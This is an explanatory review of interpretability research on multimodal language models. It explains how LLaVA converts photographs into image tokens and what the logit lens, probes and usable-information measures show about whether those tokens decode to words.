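# What the logit lens and the tuned lens show about image tokens in multimodal language models

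## How images enter a language model and how the logit lens reads them

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. People usually build one by joining two existing networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), and the language model predicts the next word from a sequence of vectors. A small trained network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's input. The image and text vectors then pass through the same layers with the same weights.

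The logit lens is a method for inspecting those layers. It takes a vector from partway through the language model and decodes it with the model's own output vocabulary, skipping the remaining layers. At positions that represent parts of an image, this often produces a word for what the part shows, such as "dog" for a dog's ear, mostly from the middle layers on. Researchers disagree about why. The visual information may already be complete when it enters the language model, with the layers only turning it into directions that the vocabulary can read. Or concepts that the model learned from text may change what the vectors represent. Much of the dispute depends on how these models are built and trained.

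### From a photograph to 576 image tokens

The standard example is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). The original version, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), combines the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, with a single matrix as projector. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and uses a version of CLIP that takes larger images. LLaVA-1.5 has versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

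Suppose someone gives the 7-billion version a photograph of a dog on grass. Software first crops or pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 in all. It flattens each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through its own 24 layers, where information flows between patches in every direction. Each image token therefore corresponds to one patch but can also carry information from others, so the token for a patch of grass may hold something about the dog beside it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, cite earlier work on vision encoders, including CLIP, in which some background patches had unusually large vectors that seemed to hold information about the whole picture.

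CLIP was trained jointly with a text encoder so that a picture and its caption would receive similar vectors. As a result, its output already gives some prominence to whatever a caption is likely to mention, before a language model processes it.

LLaVA-1.5 takes the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, which represents each patch as 1,024 numbers. The projector maps these to 4,096 numbers, the width of the 7-billion-parameter language model. The photograph thus becomes 576 image tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of training-data selection that fine-tunes the same model, gives the layer and the vector sizes. For the larger model, *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports a width of 5,120.

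Text enters the model differently. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a whole word or part of one, and each token has a fixed row in the language model's input embedding matrix. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so a text token can enter only as one of 32,000 vectors, whereas the projector can output any point in the 4,096-dimensional space. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), which describes a design similar to LLaVA's, calls such image vectors soft prompts. They take the place of words in the input but "do not correspond to discrete language tokens".

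The model then joins everything into one sequence. A short fixed system message comes first, usually followed by the 576 image tokens and then the user's question.

### Hidden states and the causal mask

Vicuna's 7-billion version has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes in its account of LLaVA-1.5. After each layer there is one vector at every position in the sequence, the hidden state. A layer does not replace the state below it but adds to it:

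h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and f is the output of its feed-forward part. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, so information passes between positions only through attention. Counting the input vector, each position has 33 states, so one photograph yields 576 × 33 = 19,008 vectors that a researcher could try to decode.

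Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and other positions. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), where Q and K hold the query and key vectors that the layer computes at every position, d is the length of each vector, and M is the causal mask. The mask is 0 where a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity where it would attend to a later one, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Language models need the mask during training because a position could otherwise copy the word it has to predict.

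If the picture comes before the question, the mask prevents anything in the question from reaching the image positions. All 19,008 states stay the same whether the user asks what colour the dog is or how many dogs there are, so words that appear there cannot have come from the question. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the same fact. It breaks hidden states down into recurring components, each with a set of typical images and a set of typical words. In deep layers, it finds components at image positions whose images and words match, although those positions have never attended to any text.

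Whether the image positions can draw on the question depends on the order of the sequence. In training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question. When the question comes first, a lens reading at the image positions can reflect the question as well as the image. The mask also restricts how patches draw on each other. LLaVA lays them out row by row, so inside the language model a patch at the bottom right can draw on one at the top left, but not the other way round. It is hard to say how much this limits the model, because the vision encoder has already mixed information in both directions.

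### The logit lens

To predict the next word, a language model takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one row per vocabulary entry, and the product is one score per entry, the logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

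p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and h is the state being inspected. In Vicuna, norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post on GPT-2. The method is attractive because it uses the model's existing prediction head and so needs no training. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), a teaching text on such methods, contrasts it with a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples for each layer. A probe requires a list of labels in advance, and it may pick out information that the model never uses for its own task.

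Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three words, and the hidden state at one patch is (2, 1). If we leave out normalisation for now, each word's logit is the dot product of the hidden state with that word's row in the unembedding matrix.

| Word | Row in W_U | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.72 |
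| grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The reading is "dog", with "grass" well behind. If the next layer adds (0, 2), the state becomes (2, 3), the logits become 2, 3 and −2, and the reading switches to "grass" with a probability of 0.73. The first coordinate is still 2, so the information about the dog is still there. The top word can therefore change because something else grew, even when the earlier content remains.

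Normalisation affects the result, though many written definitions omit it. The root mean square of (2, 1) is about 1.58, so with all learned factors at 1 the normalised state is (1.26, 0.63), and the probabilities are 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. The words keep the same ranking, but the top word's probability drops. In any real model the learned factors are unequal, so the ranking can change too.

The toy example also shows what the lens can miss. If the state had a third coordinate, making it (2, 1, 5), and every word's row had a zero there, the state's largest component would have no effect on any logit. In a real model, with 32,000 rows in 4,096 dimensions, few or no directions have no effect on any logit. But a component that raises no particular word above the others still won't change which words rank highest.

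*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) groups the logit lens with other methods that compare a hidden state with a set of stored vectors and report the words belonging to the best matches. The logit lens takes the dot product of the hidden state with each row of the unembedding matrix. The embedding lens uses the rows of the input embedding matrix and cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions. A dot product also depends on their lengths, so a word with a longer row gets a more extreme score for the same direction.

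### Ways of reporting a reading

A full reading is a distribution over 32,000 vocabulary entries at each of 576 patches and 33 depths. That is too much for anyone to look at, so each study keeps only part of it, and studies differ in which part they keep.

Neo and colleagues take the entry with the highest logit at each patch, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of words for each layer. A researcher can lay the grid over the photograph and count how many of the patches on the dog have "dog" as their top word. This strict measure records the patch in the toy example as "dog" and discards "grass", though "grass" has more than a quarter of the probability. Many entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary are also word fragments, so a patch on a sweater decodes to "swe" and a diamond pattern to "diam". Neo and colleagues completed such fragments by educated guess when they labelled their examples. Krojer and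 colleagues instead keep the top five entries and use another AI model to judge whether any of them fits the region. This method allows more synonyms and related words, but its results depend on the judge.

For other measures, the researcher chooses a word in advance and looks up its probability or rank at a given patch and layer. In the toy example, "grass" ranks second. Even a rank of 40 among 32,000 entries would be a strong sign that the state is associated with the word, although the word's probability might be tiny. Computing the score of "dog" at all 576 patches and colouring the photograph by score gives a heatmap that roughly outlines where the lens finds a dog. Neo and colleagues suggest that such maps could serve as coarse segmentations with almost no extra computation.

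These choices affect the reported results a good deal. The same hidden state can count as unreadable when judged by its top word but readable when judged by rank, so percentages from studies that score readings differently are not directly comparable.

### Why readable image positions came as a surprise

Pre-training gives a good reason to expect the lens to work on text. During pre-training, a language model predicts the next word at every position, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. The gradient of that loss pushes the final hidden state towards the row of the correct word and away from a probability-weighted average of all rows. In the toy example, if the correct next word is "dog", the average row is about (0.71, 0.27), so the push is (1, 0) − (0.71, 0.27) = (0.29, −0.27), which moves the state towards "dog" and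 away from "grass". Over billions of such steps, the model learns weights that move its states towards the vectors of upcoming words.

This explains why the lens works at the last layer. It can also work at the middle layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction that represents "dog" at the last layer can represent much the same thing some layers below. This isn't guaranteed, because a network could perform the same computation while rotating its states at every layer, and the lens would then return noise until the end. Goswami and Bompilwar list language models on which the plain lens works badly. The tuned lens tries to fix this with a trained correction for each layer.

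Image positions lack the first half of this explanation. LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and the language model frozen and trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, a step that they compare to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". In the second they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. For LLaVA-1.5 the figures in Liu and colleagues' follow-up are 558,000 and 665,000. In both stages the loss covers only the words of the assistant's answer:

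L = − Σ log p(yₜ | image, instruction, earlier answer words), summed over the answer words yₜ

No term in this sum scores what the model would predict at an image position. It is not even clear what a correct prediction would be there, because the thing that follows a patch of dog is usually another patch, and patches have no vocabulary entry. (Merullo and colleagues' design has one small exception. Their captions follow directly on the image, so the last image position has to predict the first word of the caption.)

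Training still shapes the image-token states, even though the predictions at image positions are not scored. Answer positions attend to image positions, and gradients flow back through that attention, so training makes the image-token states useful for predicting later words. It does not reward them for resembling a word. The last layer's states at image positions do not receive even this indirect training. Attention in each layer uses the states from the layer below, so no later computation uses an image position's final state, and the multimodal loss does not depend on it.

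The projector's outputs also gave no reason to expect that image tokens could be read as words. Neo and colleagues report that these outputs have no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. By that account, a picture of a car does not leave the projector as something close to the input vector for "car". Krojer and colleagues summarise the work before theirs as having found that image tokens are rarely interpretable through their nearest input embeddings.

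The language model could still use the projected vectors, although nobody could read them as words. Merullo and colleagues trained only a linear map from CLIP into GPT-J, a text-only language model, and the frozen model wrote usable captions. On the COCO image collection, it scored 0.549 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. Their own version of MAGMA, a system that also trains the image encoder and small modules inside the language model, scored 0.475. The score fell to 0.223 with an image encoder trained without language, and to 0.052 with a randomly initialised copy of that encoder. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a similar model, also with a frozen language model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarises their result as showing that visual representations are converted to textual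 ones at particular neurons in the deeper layers, not the early ones.

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5's image positions and found words for the objects in the patches. They called this surprising because the standard justification of the lens rests on next-word training, which those positions never had. They tentatively suggest that transformers build up predictions by promoting words in vocabulary space, and that this carries over to image positions even when a model has only been fine-tuned on multimodal tasks. This is somewhat plausible, since the weights that run at an image position are the same ones that text training shaped to move states towards words. Results from LLaVA alone can't show whether those weights are enough, because its second training stage also changes the language model. Krojer and colleagues trained only a projector and left the text-trained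 language model unchanged, and for most of their models the logit lens still finds words at many image positions in the later layers. The effect therefore doesn't require multimodal fine-tuning of the language model.

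## Two explanations of why image tokens decode as words

Researchers explain logit lens results at image positions in two ways. Neo and colleagues write that the layers refine image tokens towards vocabulary entries. This is consistent with the language model receiving the object's category as part of the image input and only re-expressing it. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), which applies the same lens to LLaVA-1.5, describes the model as guessing at random up to the middle layers and then gradually identifying the objects. On this account, the language model itself recognises the objects. Both explanations rest on the same kind of curve, a lens score that starts low and climbs from the middle layers on, and the curve alone is not enough to choose between them.

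### The alignment account and the reshaping account

On the alignment account, the vision encoder has already recognized a patch as part of a dog before the language model starts, and the projector passes this information on. The projector's output encodes it along a direction that does not match the unembedding matrix's row for "dog", so the lens misses it. The language model's layers then turn the state towards that row, because text pre-training shaped their weights to move states towards word vectors. The lens shows the word in the middle layers, but a suitable probe could have detected the dog at layer 0, the language model's input.

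Merullo and colleagues' captioning results support the starting point. The linear map they trained can do very little recognition itself, so CLIP's output must already have contained much of the information needed for a caption.

On the reshaping account, the language model's layers apply knowledge that the encoder lacks, so the states at image positions come to represent something new. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom name the part of an animal that a patch shows or list everything people associate with a landmark. The language model has learned a great deal of this from text. For example, the state for a patch on a tower might come to represent Paris. The decoded words would then partly reflect the language model's concepts, and a model with different concepts would build different content from the same image tokens.

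Both explanations can be partly true. A patch may already be identifiable as a tower when it enters the language model, and its representation may then become more similar to that of the word "tower" over several layers while the model adds the association with "Paris". The contribution of each process could also differ between models and between kinds of words, since naming a colour requires less background knowledge than naming a city.

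### How a lens score can rise with no gain in content

Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional states and two words. The unembedding row for "dog" is (1, 0) and the row for "cat" is (−1, 0). At some layer, every dog patch has the state (0, 1) and every cat patch has the state (0, −1). All the logits are then 0, so the logit lens gives each word a probability of 0.5 for every patch.

The next layer adds (1, −1) to the dog patches and (−1, 1) to the cat patches. This rotates both by a quarter turn, moving the dog patches to (1, 0) and the cat patches to (−1, 0).

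| Patch | State before | Lens before | State after | Lens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 1) | dog 0.50, cat 0.50 | (1, 0) | dog 0.88, cat 0.12 |
| Cat | (0, −1) | dog 0.50, cat 0.50 | (−1, 0) | dog 0.12, cat 0.88 |

The top word is now correct for every patch, and a plot of lens accuracy would jump from chance to 100%. But a linear probe trained on the earlier states would already have been perfect, because it only has to check whether the second coordinate is positive. The jump therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the animals in this layer. For the same reason, a lens curve doesn't justify the phrase "random guessing" in *Reading Images Like Texts*. A 50/50 reading shows that the vocabulary rows can't separate the states, but another readout, such as a probe, may separate them easily.

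Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens is a kind of linear probe that uses the unembedding matrix instead of trained directions. When its score changes between layers, either the content of the hidden states or their fit with those fixed directions may have changed.

### What layers can and cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what the layers can do. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, computing on X cannot increase it:

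I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), for any function t

When only a fixed system message precedes the photograph, the image tokens at layer 0 determine all the image-position states at layer 1, those determine the states at layer 2, and so on. Taken together, the 576 states at layer 16 therefore can't hold more information about the photograph than the 576 image tokens that entered the model. A single position can still gain information, because attention may move information about a dog into the position for a patch of grass to its right.

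If this were the only notion of information, it would settle the dispute too easily, since no layer of any network could ever add anything about its input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the decrypted one. It is nevertheless useless to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader may use:

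H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the correct answer y given input x, and ∅ means no input. The difference is the usable information, which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method.

In the toy example, let dogs and cats be equally common, so that the label carries one bit. The state provides the whole bit in the ordinary sense both before and after the turn, and linear probes can also use the whole bit both times. A reader restricted to the lens or a fixed guess gets 0 bits before the turn and 0.82 bits after it. (The lens gives the correct word a probability of 0.88, and −log₂ 0.88 is about 0.18.)

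Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says instead that a transformation "can only make existing information more usable". The mathematics is the same, but "create" suggests reshaping, while "make more usable" suggests alignment.

A rise in usable information for linear probes would be stronger evidence that the language model is doing the work than a rise for the lens. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can encode a property so nonlinearly that a restricted reader can extract little of it. Suppose dog patches lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and cat patches at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Linear probes get 0 bits about the animal from these states. If a layer then computes the product of the two coordinates, which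 is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the probes get the full bit. Supporters of the alignment account could say that the states encoded the animal all along, while supporters of the reshaping account could reply that it became linearly decodable only inside the language model. This disagreement is partly about words, so it is more useful to report which probes and lenses can recover the property at each layer.

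Layers can also add associations. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate and a word "leash" with the row (0, 0, 1), and a layer adds (0, 0, 2) to every state whose first coordinate is positive. The dog state changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 2), and the top word changes from "dog" to "leash", even if the photograph contains no leash. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the layer computes the third coordinate from the first alone, using a link between dogs and leashes that comes from the weights.

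### Four processes inside the language model

Descriptions of image tokens "becoming semantic" often run together four processes that can occur separately.

The alignment account strictly needs only the image tokens' hidden states to change direction. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares models that place image tokens in the input sequence with models that inject visual information separately at each layer. In its three-dimensional projections of the hidden states, the image tokens in the sequence gradually merge with the text tokens, while the injected ones stay apart. The paper describes this movement as visual tokens being "reshaped toward the language space", but in the terms used here it is evidence of alignment, since the plots can't show whether the token for a patch of a dog has gained any content.

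**Mixing between image tokens.** Attention can copy information from one patch to another. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this contributes. The study applied the logit lens to the patches in 2,840 outlined parts, such as ears and tails, from 567 photographs of animals and people. Each part's score depends on the highest rank its name reaches in any of its patches, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means first place. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a rank of about 8. LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, a similar model built on a different language model, averaged about 0.8 or higher.

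Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between a part's patches and the rest of the picture:

- When they blocked it only in the language model, scores fell slightly.
- When they blocked it in both CLIP and the language model, scores collapsed.
- When they blocked it only in CLIP, scores recovered most of the way to normal.

The language model hardly needs to mix information from different patches to name the parts in normal input, because CLIP has already done so, but it can do much of the mixing itself when the input is impoverished. The recovery can't come only from changing the direction of each patch's representation, because it disappears when the patches can't attend to their surroundings. But the experiment leaves the language model's feed-forward layers running in every condition, so it doesn't show how much they add at a single position. Recovery may also combine two processes,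 with attention bringing in the fact that the animal is a cat and stored knowledge about cats then helping to identify the tail.

The core of the reshaping account is that the language model adds stored knowledge to image tokens, as in the leash example. Krojer and colleagues found a simple case in images of printed text. At a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word in English. They had kept the language model frozen, so the association must have come from text pre-training. Their method still returned "couch" at the same patch, which suggests that the model added the continuation without replacing the original content.

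Other cases are harder to classify. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches. When the researchers replaced those image tokens with an average vector, the numbers remained and the model's description of the picture did not change. They suggest that the numbers may be artifacts of the language model's processing. Attention could also have carried a count over from the apples, which would make mixing the cause.

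**Influence of the question.** *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) finds that when the instruction comes before the image, the image-token states mark which objects the instruction concerns. This effect differs from knowledge stored in the weights because it changes with the prompt while the weights stay the same.

### Which processes are top-down, and which the mask rules out

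In neuroscience, top-down signals usually run from higher brain areas back to lower ones and carry goals or expectations. A single forward pass has no such feedback, because each layer's output goes only to later layers. During generation, each new token starts another pass, but the causal mask keeps the states at earlier positions fixed, so the model's answer can't change the states at the image tokens either.

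Song and colleagues use "top-down" to describe what the signal does. In that sense, the question's influence is top-down, because a goal stated in language changes how the model represents an unchanged picture. The term fits stored knowledge only loosely. Stored knowledge resembles a learned expectation, but it is the same for every task, and CLIP's own layers also apply regularities learned in training without anyone calling them top-down. Changes of direction and mixing between patches involve no goal and need no expectation about the scene, so calling them top-down is confusing.

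When the image comes first, the causal mask prevents the question from influencing the image tokens and later patches from influencing earlier ones. The weights still apply stored knowledge at every position, whatever that position can attend to. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, infer from the mask that image tokens placed before the question contain only information available from the image. This is correct in the sense of the data processing inequality, but it doesn't mean that every word decoded from those tokens describes something in the picture, as the "potato" example shows.

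Putting the image first has this effect only if the mask is causal. PaliGemma, for example, lets image positions attend to the prompt that follows them. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) measured a small amount of attention from PaliGemma's image positions to its text positions. With a causal mask, that amount would have been exactly zero.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

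The accounts make different predictions about four kinds of test.

| Test | Alignment alone | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe at each layer | Labels are as easy to recover at layer 0 as in the middle layers | Recovery improves with depth, most of all for labels that need background knowledge |
| Compare patches with one another | The pattern of similarities stays roughly the same | Things that look different but belong together become more similar |
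| Keep the encoder and change the language model | The same properties remain recoverable | What is recoverable depends on what the language model knows |
| Transplant late states into early layers | Any gain comes from a more readable format | Gains concentrate on questions that need the added knowledge |

Probes need care because they learn from their labels. A probe trained to pick out patches of things found in Paris may simply learn what the Eiffel Tower looks like. A better test uses kinds of object that the probe has not seen. For example, a researcher could train a probe to detect mammals using dogs, cats, parrots and trout, then test it on bats. A probe that relies on appearance will misclassify bats because they have wings. If the probe succeeds in the middle layers but fails at layer 0, the language model has probably contributed something. Testing at layer 0 is essential because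 CLIP learned from captions and may already group bats with mammals. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* also describes a conditional version of usable information, which would measure how much a middle-layer state adds for a probe that already has the layer-0 state. If the middle-layer state were only a rotation of the layer-0 state, a linear probe would gain nothing from it.

Success at layer 0 is more informative than failure. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) synthesises images to match a concept's text representation, and acknowledges that a recognisable image demonstrates alignment, but an unrecognisable one may only mean that the optimisation failed. Lenses and probes can also miss content that is present. Other lenses find words at layer 0, so a low logit-lens score there is poor evidence that the content is missing.

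Comparing patches with each other is an attractive test because it needs no vocabulary. A rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the toy dog and cat have a similarity of −1 before and after the quarter turn. Other harmless changes do alter the similarity. Adding (0, 3) to both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) raises it from −1 to 0.8, although the two remain just as easy to tell apart. Subtracting the average state first removes this effect. Even then, similarities can change because a layer stretches some directions more than others, so a changed pattern supports reshaping only if the new neighbours share a meaning that they did not share at layer 0. Shanbhag and colleagues report that image patches in PaliGemma already have meaningful neighbours at the projector's output, which favours alignment. Their evidence is one hand-picked patch and its five nearest neighbours, which is far too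 little to prove this.

The most direct test of reshaping is whether it depends on the language model's knowledge, but there is little evidence on this. When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered fully, while the two 7-billion-parameter models did not. All three use the same type of CLIP encoder, so the difference arises after it. But a larger language model also has more layers and wider states, which could help with mixing without any extra knowledge about animals. Takishita and colleagues also counted how often LLaVA's training data mention each part together with its animal, and found no clear relation to how well the lens identified the part. This suggests that knowledge from those examples was not responsible, but the count leaves out text pre-training, where most of the language model's knowledge comes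 from. A cleaner experiment would pair one encoder with two language models of the same size, only one of which had been trained on text about certain animals.

Copying image-token states from late layers into early ones tests whether the model can use what the later layers produce. If the copied states improve its answers, they may contain new associations, or they may only present the old content in a form that text-trained weights can use more easily. Comparing results across question types could distinguish these explanations. A better format should help with both "What colour is the tower?" and "Which city is this?", whereas added knowledge should help mainly with the city. Shanbhag and colleagues instead copied early states into late layers, which tests whether the model needs the later changes.

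## What the plain logit lens finds at image positions

The simplest evidence about image tokens comes from running the logit lens on many photographs and counting how often the tokens decode to words that fit the image, and at what depth. Both the alignment and reshaping accounts have to explain these counts, but the counts can't show which account is correct.

### How often an object's patches decode to its name

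Neo and colleagues measured how often the logit lens's top word at an object's patches in LLaVA-1.5 was the exact name of the object's class. They used 170 photographs from COCO, each with an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, which they describe as about half the image's width and a third of its height. Such an object covers about 12 × 8 = 96 patches of the 24 by 24 grid. They computed the share of matching patches at each layer and kept the highest share for each photograph. These highest shares averaged 23.7%, or about 23 of the 96 patches.

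Keeping the best layer for each photograph raises this figure, but the count is otherwise strict. A patch on a dog's ear counts as a miss if it decodes to "ear" or "puppy". Takishita and colleagues looked up ranks instead of top words and found the names of animal parts at about rank 8 in the best patch. Many of the other 73 patches could therefore have a fitting word just below the top one, or a different fitting word at the top.

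A word picked at random from 32,000 would match about 0.003% of the time, so 23.7% is far above chance. But chance is an easy standard to beat, because a model whose image tokens often decoded to "person" regardless of the picture would also beat it on photographs of people. Comparing correct names with incorrect ones is more informative.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models represent different languages and kinds of input in one shared space. As part of that study, they applied the logit lens to image patches in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and of Chameleon, which Meta trained on images and text together. They took labels from COCO, which divides each photograph into named regions, and gave a patch a region's label if the region filled more than half of it. They then compared the lens probability of that label with that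 of a randomly chosen category. In LLaVA, the correct labels scored much higher than the random ones, which stayed near zero. In Chameleon, the correct labels scored higher at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Chameleon nevertheless responds to word vectors at image positions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden states at patches of one colour with the unembedding row for another colour's name, the model tended to report the new colour. Later positions could evidently use a word direction even though the states of the model's own image tokens rarely pointed that way.

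Neither count shows that the word "dog" is confined to the patches showing the dog. Neo and colleagues report the match rate only for the object's own patches, and a randomly chosen category usually isn't in the photograph. Veikherman and colleagues tested location more directly in two newer models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took the lens rank of an object's name inside and outside its bounding box at every layer, and trained a small classifier on these ranks to tell the two regions apart. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen inside region higher than a randomly chosen outside one, was 0.90 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.81 on Qwen2.5-VL. Guessing would give 0.5. The name is therefore usually stronger on the object than elsewhere, but there are many exceptions.

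Results also vary a lot between models. Neo and colleagues repeated their count on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, with 253 photographs. Only 6.5% of patches matched, less than a third of LLaVA's figure. The two models differ in their encoders, projectors, training and vocabularies, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Qwen2-VL has some matches in its early layers, where LLaVA has essentially none, and Neo and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL's projector gives the language model a better starting point. They conclude that image tokens generally become more word-like with depth in models that join an encoder to a language model. Two models are weak evidence for this, although Krojer and colleagues' later results support it.

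### Words for the whole picture

Captions provide a looser standard, because they name things in a picture but don't give their locations. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, decoded the image tokens of 400 photographs from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a handmade test set of images and captions. They measured recall, the share of caption words that appear among the decoded words. If the decoded words for a picture captioned "a dog on grass" included "dog" and "grass" but not "a" or "on", recall would be 0.5. Average recall rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell from about layer 33.

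Wei and colleagues studied two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but they don't say which one the curve shows or how many layers it has. The curve falls from layer 33, which rules out the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, with its 32 layers, but fits the 13-billion version, which has 40. In their limitations section, they say they tested one model and list LLaVA among those still to try, so the curve probably comes from InstructBLIP.

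If the curve does come from InstructBLIP, it shows that words for the picture become readable with depth, but it can't show that they appear at the right places, because InstructBLIP's image tokens do not correspond to patches. A small transformer between the encoder and the language model extracts features from the picture, using the user's instruction to select them, so the instruction could also have influenced which words appear before the language model processed the tokens.

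Wrong words also don't lower recall. If the image tokens decode to hundreds of different words, some will match the caption by chance, and a layer that returns ordinary words will get more chance matches than one that returns fragments and symbols. This could explain part of the rise from 0.1 to 0.39. Comparing the decoded words with captions of other pictures would show how much.

Wu and colleagues ran such a comparison with a different score. For 1,000 COCO photographs, they summed the lens probabilities of the caption's nouns at each patch and averaged the sums over the patches. They did the same with the caption that shared the fewest nouns with the correct one, adjusting for the number of nouns. The correct caption scored higher in both LLaVA and Chameleon. Chameleon therefore passes the test for whole pictures but fails the one for individual patches. Its readings may reflect the scene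 more than the location, or the caption score may detect weaker effects because it combines several words.

In these tests, the question "What is in the image?" comes before the picture, so the image tokens can attend to it. This may raise the probability of object names in general. But the question doesn't indicate which objects are present, so it can't be the reason the correct names score higher than the incorrect ones.

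### Finer words and words in other languages

Some readings are more specific than COCO's labels. On the patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "cross" as well as the fragment of "diamond". In a photograph of a child in a go-kart, patches on the face decoded to "look" and "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze", where one might expect "face". All of these would count as failures under exact matching.

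The word "gaze" describes what the child is doing, so it could reflect the language model's own interpretation of the scene, but it could also come from CLIP, since captions often mention where people are looking. These are selected examples, and Neo and colleagues don't report how common such words are.

Image tokens from a photograph of a switch decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work with the lens had shown that when Llama models process text in languages other than English, their intermediate states tend to decode to English.

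Wu and colleagues' results for text show how strong this tendency is. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the lens probability of the actual next word with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English word was clearly more probable, and it remained so until layer 31, near the end of the model. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and the intermediate states for English text were closer to Chinese words.

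They explain this with a "semantic hub", a term from neuroscience for a brain region that combines information from the different senses. They hypothesize that the middle layers map inputs with similar meanings to similar states, whatever the language or medium, and that the lens can decode those states into the language that dominated training. The Chinese and Korean words at image positions are consistent with a shared space, but not with one that is mostly English. But a few examples are weak evidence against a pattern found in a thousand passages. The words for "year" in several languages may have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, in which case a small difference in the state could determine which of them ranks first.

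### Colours, materials and shapes

There is much less evidence for attributes than for objects. Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA on images filled with a single colour (red, green, blue or black). At the best intermediate layers, the correct colour was the top word at slightly more than 20% of patches, which is low for images that contain nothing else.

The sample is also smaller than it seems. Wu and colleagues report 2,304 patches, which is 4 × 576, or one image per colour. Patches of a uniform image differ in little except position, so they are hardly independent tests. The 20% is an average over the four colours, so each colour word could have come first at 20% of its patches, or one could have come first at 80% and the others at none.

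The order of the prompt matters more here than it did for objects. The question "What is the color in the image?" came before the picture, so every patch could attend to the word "color". Wu and colleagues used "white" as a baseline, which helps to show that the correct colour gains more than colour words in general, but we can't tell from this whether colour words would have reached the top if the prompt hadn't asked about colour.

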